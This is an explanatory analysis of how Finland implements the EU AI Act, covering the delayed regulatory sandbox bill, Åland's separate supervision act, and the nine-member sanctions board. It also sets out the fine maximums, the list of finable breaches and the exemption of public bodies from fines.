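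By February 2026 the ministry was rewriting the division of tasks. TEM's minutes, *EU:n tekoälyasetuksen kansallisen toimeenpanon työryhmä, 31. kokous* (2026), describe a model in which Traficom has overall responsibility and the law defines every authority's role from the application to the end of the test. The supervising authority could stop a test temporarily, but only Traficom could stop it permanently. If the bill keeps this rule, Traficom will, unusually, have the final decision on a system that another authority supervises.

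The delay was partly due to the rewriting and partly because Finland had to wait for the Commission's detailed rules on sandboxes, which were still in draft in December 2025. The law was originally planned to take effect on 1 February 2026, with the sandbox provisions applying from April. In September 2025 Laitinen expected the bill in the spring of 2026, and the ministry later moved it to late August. On 16 October 2026 Hannes Snellman still described it as in preparation at the ministry, with publication estimated for that month. It is unclear whether the bill has since reached Parliament.

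Traficom had been preparing to open the sandbox on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus has moved the EU deadline to August 2027, so Finland is behind its own plan but not yet in breach of EU law. The new deadline looks achievable if the Government submits the bill soon.

The authorities estimated that the second bill would cost them €13–14 million over 2026–2029, and the finance ministry expected them to cover most of that from existing budgets. Fees will bring in little, since small companies and start-ups can normally use the sandbox free of charge. The ministry supported Traficom as host of the sandbox but considered the planned technical test environment unnecessary. It preferred to spend the money on advice about the law that only authorities can give. That is a reasonable priority, because companies can buy computing power elsewhere.

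### Systems that belong to the AI Office

The AI Office supervises some of the AI that Finns use most, either because the provider also made the underlying model or because the AI is part of a very large online platform or search engine. ChatGPT now meets both conditions. The Commission designated it a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act on 31 August 2026, according to Erkki Mervaala's *Digipalvelusäädös alkaa suitsia tekoälypalveluita* (2026), a post on the blog of the Finnish research community Rajapinta. ChatGPT has about 159 million monthly users in the EU, above the threshold of 45 million. Anthropic's Claude is thought to be below the threshold, but the AI Office supervises it too because Anthropic makes both the model and the chatbot.

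Mervaala argues that the Digital Services Act may come to restrain such services more than the AI Act does, because the Digital Services Act requires the largest ones to assess and reduce their risks to society. This is plausible for ChatGPT but less so for a recruitment program with a few hundred business customers. Such a program is high-risk under the AI Act but far too small for those duties to apply.

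If ChatGPT fails to mark the images it generates, the AI Office deals with OpenAI. But if a Finnish company publishes a deepfake made with ChatGPT without disclosing that it is AI-generated, Traficom deals with the company as the deployer.

### Åland's own law

The parliament of Åland, a self-governing group of islands, adopted a separate act on the supervision of AI on 3 June 2026. Ålandsdelegationen, the body that reviews whether Åland's laws stay within its powers, found no obstacle to the act's entry into force (*Utlåtande över följande av lagtinget 3.6.2026 antagna landskapslagar*, 2026). Åland intended the act to take effect as soon as possible.

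Åland's act involves only two authorities. The Government of Åland is both the general market surveillance authority and the notifying authority. Datainspektionen, the islands' data protection authority, supervises the Annex III systems that the AI Act reserves for such authorities. Neither is among the 15 bodies on the mainland. Åland also has its own rules on a sanctions board. It has no plans for its own sandbox, and its government has asked for access to the mainland's instead.

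Åland's act applies only where Åland has the power to legislate. Police matters and telecommunications are the state's responsibility, so mainland authorities supervise AI in those areas. Åland considers health care and the supply of electricity and water its own responsibility. The Self-Government Act, which divides these powers, does not mention AI, and according to the draft sandbox bill, this leaves some room for interpretation.

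## Who can be fined, how much, and who decides?

The sanctions board, which has nine officials, decides every fine under the Supervision Act. It can fine companies and other private organisations, but not public authorities or Finland's two national churches. For a large company that uses a prohibited practice, the maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Government originally wanted the supervisory authorities to impose the smaller fines themselves, but the Constitutional Law Committee objected.

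### Why Parliament gave every fine to one board

Under the bill, the authority in charge of a case could impose a fine of up to €100,000, and a board drawn from the authorities would decide larger fines. The board would also decide every fine on a notified body, whatever the amount. Customs had little experience of imposing fines, so Tukes would handle all fines concerning toys.

The ministry's consultation draft set the limit at €300,000. The Government lowered it, partly because many respondents wanted the authorities to impose fines consistently. Finland already had a €100,000 limit for Traficom's fines under the Digital Services Act. The Government also dropped a minimum fine, because the AI Act has none and any particular figure was hard to justify.

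Other comments had less effect. Some respondents asked whether the authorities needed more powers than market surveillance law gave them. The Government thought they did not, and considered an order to correct a system more effective than a published warning. Respondents also asked when a fine would be "manifestly unreasonable" and so could not be imposed. The Government declined to give detailed guidance because the answer depends too much on the case.

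The Government expected fines above €100,000 to be rare because few AI providers would be under Finnish supervision. If so, the board would seldom have met, and could have done little to keep the authorities' smaller fines consistent.

In *Valiokunnan lausunto PeVL 33/2025 vp* (2025), the Constitutional Law Committee (Perustuslakivaliokunta) objected first that the rules on fines were hard to understand. Ten sections of the bill dealt with fines, mostly by referring to articles of the AI Act, so readers would have struggled to work out what was punishable. The maximum fines were also unclear, because the bill referred to four paragraphs of Article 99 without specifying which one applied to which breach.

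The bill also lacked an express duty to make each fine proportionate to the breach. The committee considered such a duty essential because the maximum fines were so high. It had earlier called fines of up to €40,000 relatively large, especially for individuals, and the AI Act allows up to €35 million even for an individual. The committee would have found such a maximum constitutionally problematic in a purely Finnish law, but the EU regulation did not allow Finland to lower it.

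The committee objected to letting the authorities decide the smaller fines, because they might treat similar breaches differently and a single official might decide a fine of almost €100,000. The concern about a single official did not apply to the Data Protection Ombudsman's office or the Financial Supervisory Authority, which would have used bodies with several members. The committee still required the limit on these fines to be lowered, but did not specify a figure.

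The Commerce Committee (Eduskunnan talousvaliokunta) removed the limit, so the board decides every fine. The committee expected this to make early decisions more uniform and predictable, but did not rule out changing it once the authorities have more experience. It also added the maximum fines and a proportionality test in a new section 23.

### How the board works

Traficom names the board's chair, and the Data Protection Ombudsman names the vice-chair. The Finnish Supervisory Agency names three members. Tukes, Fimea, the Energy Authority and the Financial Supervisory Authority name one each, and Customs names none. The Agency has three seats because it took over the work of authorities that would have had one each. This gives it a third of the votes, while the Ombudsman has one vote despite supervising more of the AI Act than the Agency does.

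Every member has a deputy and serves for three years. Members must be officials who know AI systems, the relevant law and supervision in their own field, and they must act independently. The chair and vice-chair also need legal expertise. The board has no staff and meets only when there is a case.

A case goes through the following steps:

1. The supervisory authority investigates and proposes a fine. The board cannot open a case itself.
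2. An official presents the case to the board. According to the bill, this official normally comes from the authority that proposed the fine.
3. The board checks that it has a quorum: the chair or vice-chair, a member from the proposing authority, and at least half of the other members. This normally means six people.
4. The majority decides. The board can accept the proposed amount, raise it, lower it or refuse to impose a fine. If the votes are equal, the outcome that is milder for the party facing the fine wins.

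This procedure only partly separates investigation from decision, because the authority that wants the fine also presents the case and has a member who votes on it. But that member can easily be outvoted, and someone involved in the decision needs to understand medical devices or credit scoring. The procedure is still better for the company than the one in the bill, which would have let the investigating authority impose a fine of up to €100,000 without consulting any other authority.

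The late rewriting of the bill seems to have left two gaps. The Commerce Committee deleted a section that let the notifying authorities propose fines on notified bodies and barred Customs from proposing fines. Under the Act as Eduskunta passed it, only market surveillance authorities can propose fines, and two of the four notifying authorities are ministries without that role. The Act does not bar Customs from proposing fines, but the board could not reach a quorum on a proposal from Customs because Customs has no member to attend.

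### How large the fines can be

Section 23 sets three maximum fines, each given as a fixed amount and as a percentage of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year. The higher figure applies to large companies, and the lower one to micro, small and medium-sized companies.

| Breach | Fixed amount | Share of turnover | Maximum at €1 billion turnover (large company) | Maximum at €10 million turnover (small or medium-sized company) |
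|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | €35 million | 7% | €70 million | €700,000 |
| High-risk and transparency obligations; notified bodies' duties | €15 million | 3% | €30 million | €300,000 |
| False, incomplete or misleading information | €7.5 million | 1% | €10 million | €100,000 |

For a prohibited practice, the large company's maximum fine is €70 million (7 per cent of €1 billion), because this is more than €35 million. The smaller company's maximum is €700,000 (7 per cent of €10 million), because this is less than €35 million.

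The difference is greatest for companies near the boundary between medium-sized and large. Under the EU definition, a medium-sized company has fewer than 250 employees and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. A company with a turnover of €49 million that meets the definition can be fined at most €3.43 million for a prohibited practice. If it outgrows the definition, the maximum rises to €35 million, even if its turnover has hardly changed.

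The Digital Omnibus on AI may have softened this jump. According to Hannes Snellman, it extended simplified obligations for small and medium-sized companies to small mid-caps, which are somewhat larger. Section 23 as enacted does not mention small mid-caps. If the extension covers fines, a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million would face at most €7 million for a prohibited practice instead of €35 million, and Finland would have to update the section.

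The percentages also lower the fines that most individuals could face. A self-employed person counts as a micro company, so a consultant with a turnover of €100,000 can be fined at most €7,000 for a prohibited practice.

Removing the €100,000 limit helped small companies most. A company with a turnover of €3 million can be fined at most €90,000 for breaching a transparency obligation, so under the bill the board would never have decided its case.

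Actual fines should usually be well below the maximum. The board must consider the factors in the AI Act, including how serious the breach and its consequences were, how long the breach lasted, any earlier breaches, the company's size and any fines it has received for the same activity under other EU laws. The board must not impose a fine if the breach is minor or the fine would be manifestly unreasonable. In the bill's example of a minor breach, a company notices its mistake, corrects it immediately on its own initiative and so prevents serious effects.

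### Why only precisely defined breaches lead to fines

The board can impose a fine only if the breach is listed in sections 14–22 and was intentional or negligent. The list does not cover all of the AI Act's obligations. Because the fines resemble criminal penalties, the Government thought companies must be able to tell in advance what is punishable. Many requirements for high-risk systems depend on words such as "appropriate", and the technical standards that would make them concrete were not ready. The Government therefore left the vaguer requirements off the list.

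The list covers a provider's main duties, from risk management to the conformity assessment, but leaves out the general requirements for training data quality, accuracy and cybersecurity. If a recruitment program ranks women too low because its training data were skewed, but the provider has tested and documented the program as required, the board cannot fine the provider for the poor data alone. The Ombudsman can order a correction, and the board can fine a provider that discovers its system breaks the rules but does not correct it immediately.

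This is a serious limitation, because discrimination is one of the main dangers in the areas listed in Annex III. It may also be challenged under EU law, because Article 99 calls for fines for breaches of whole articles. The Government justified its shorter list by citing the same article's requirement of procedural safeguards. The Constitutional Law Committee gave this interpretation only cautious support, saying that, according to the information it had received, some national discretion could not be entirely ruled out.

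The list contains five duties for deployers of high-risk systems: overseeing the system, reporting risks, reporting serious incidents, keeping logs and informing employees. It does not include the AI literacy duty or the duty of some deployers to assess effects on fundamental rights.

The Commerce Committee shortened the list further. It removed accessibility requirements, which other laws already enforce, and wrongful CE marking, which is already a criminal offence. It also removed the deployer's duty to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them. The committee thought this duty probably overlapped with data protection law and doubted that the AI Act's penalty rules, in Article 99, covered it. That doubt is debatable, because the bill had included the duty among those in Article 26, which Article 99 covers.

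### Prohibitions that the Finnish list lacks

The committee replaced the bill's general reference to Article 5, on prohibited practices, with the text of seven prohibitions. It left out the ban on certain law enforcement uses of real-time biometric identification, which only an authority can breach in Finland. Companies can now read in the Finnish Act itself what they may be fined for.

However, the list does not change when the EU changes Article 5, so it lacks the Digital Omnibus's new prohibitions on non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material. The bill's general reference would probably have covered them. In mid-October 2026, Hannes Snellman's overview still listed only the original Finnish laws and the bill on the regulatory sandbox.

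Unless Parliament has amended the list since then, the board cannot fine anyone for breaching the new prohibitions. The Ombudsman can still order a prohibited system off the market, and criminal law covers child sexual abuse material. But a later amendment would probably not allow fines for earlier conduct, so the delay may let some providers escape a fine permanently.

No fine under the Supervision Act appears to have become public by early December 2026. Most of the obligations are recent or do not apply yet, so the lack of public fines does not show that the board is lenient or that companies comply.

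### Public bodies and churches

Under section 24, the board cannot fine state or municipal authorities, state enterprises, joint municipal authorities, wellbeing services counties (which run public health care), or independent public institutions such as the social insurance institution Kela. The exemption also covers the Office of the President, as well as the Evangelical Lutheran and Orthodox churches and their parishes. Limited companies owned by the state or a municipality are not on the list, so the board can presumably fine them.

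The AI Act lets each country decide how far public bodies can be fined. The Finnish Government exempted them, following a similar exemption in the Data Protection Act and the Constitutional Law Committee's earlier view that authorities can face only criminal penalties, not administrative fines. Officials already risk criminal liability for their official acts. A fine would also largely move public money from one budget to another, perhaps at the expense of the people who depend on the service.

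The argument against the exemption is that public bodies use AI in some of the most sensitive areas, including benefits, policing and migration. People applying to Kela for benefits also cannot go elsewhere, as dissatisfied bank customers can. The exemption also treats similar users differently. If a private employer and a city both fail to keep the logs of the same recruitment program, only the employer risks a fine. The company that sold them the program remains liable for its own breaches, but a city that develops its own system is exempt from fines as both provider and deployer.

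Public bodies must still obey orders. An authority can require them to correct a system or stop using it, and can back the order with a conditional fine, which becomes payable only if they disobey. It can also threaten to have the work done at their expense. One example in the bill mainly concerns public services. If a deployer has not assessed a system's effects on fundamental rights, the authority can order the assessment and, if necessary, set a conditional fine.

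Such orders can stop a harmful system but do not punish past use, so a city that runs an unlawful system for a year and switches it off when ordered pays no fine. The exemption gives public authorities less reason to check a system before using it, which matters most where the public has no alternative.

### Time limits, double punishment and appeals

The board cannot impose a fine more than five years after a breach. If the breach continues, the five years start when it ends. A company that uses a banned system from March 2026 until March 2028 therefore risks a fine until March 2033.

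The board also cannot fine anyone who is a suspect or defendant in a pending criminal case about the same act, or who has already received a final judgment for it. This bar covers only criminal cases. If a company unlawfully infers its employees' emotions, for example, the Ombudsman's office might also fine it under data protection law. The Supervision Act does not expressly prevent a second fine, but the board must take the first into account.

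The law also protects individuals suspected of a crime from having to incriminate themselves. The authorities cannot use a conditional fine to force them to hand over information about the suspected crime, and the board cannot fine them for withholding it.

A company can appeal the board's fine to an administrative court. The board has no staff to defend its decision, so according to the bill the authority that proposed the fine normally drafts the board's response. Appeals against supervisory orders and conditional fines follow the Market Surveillance Act. The Legal Register Centre collects the board's fines, as it does criminal fines.
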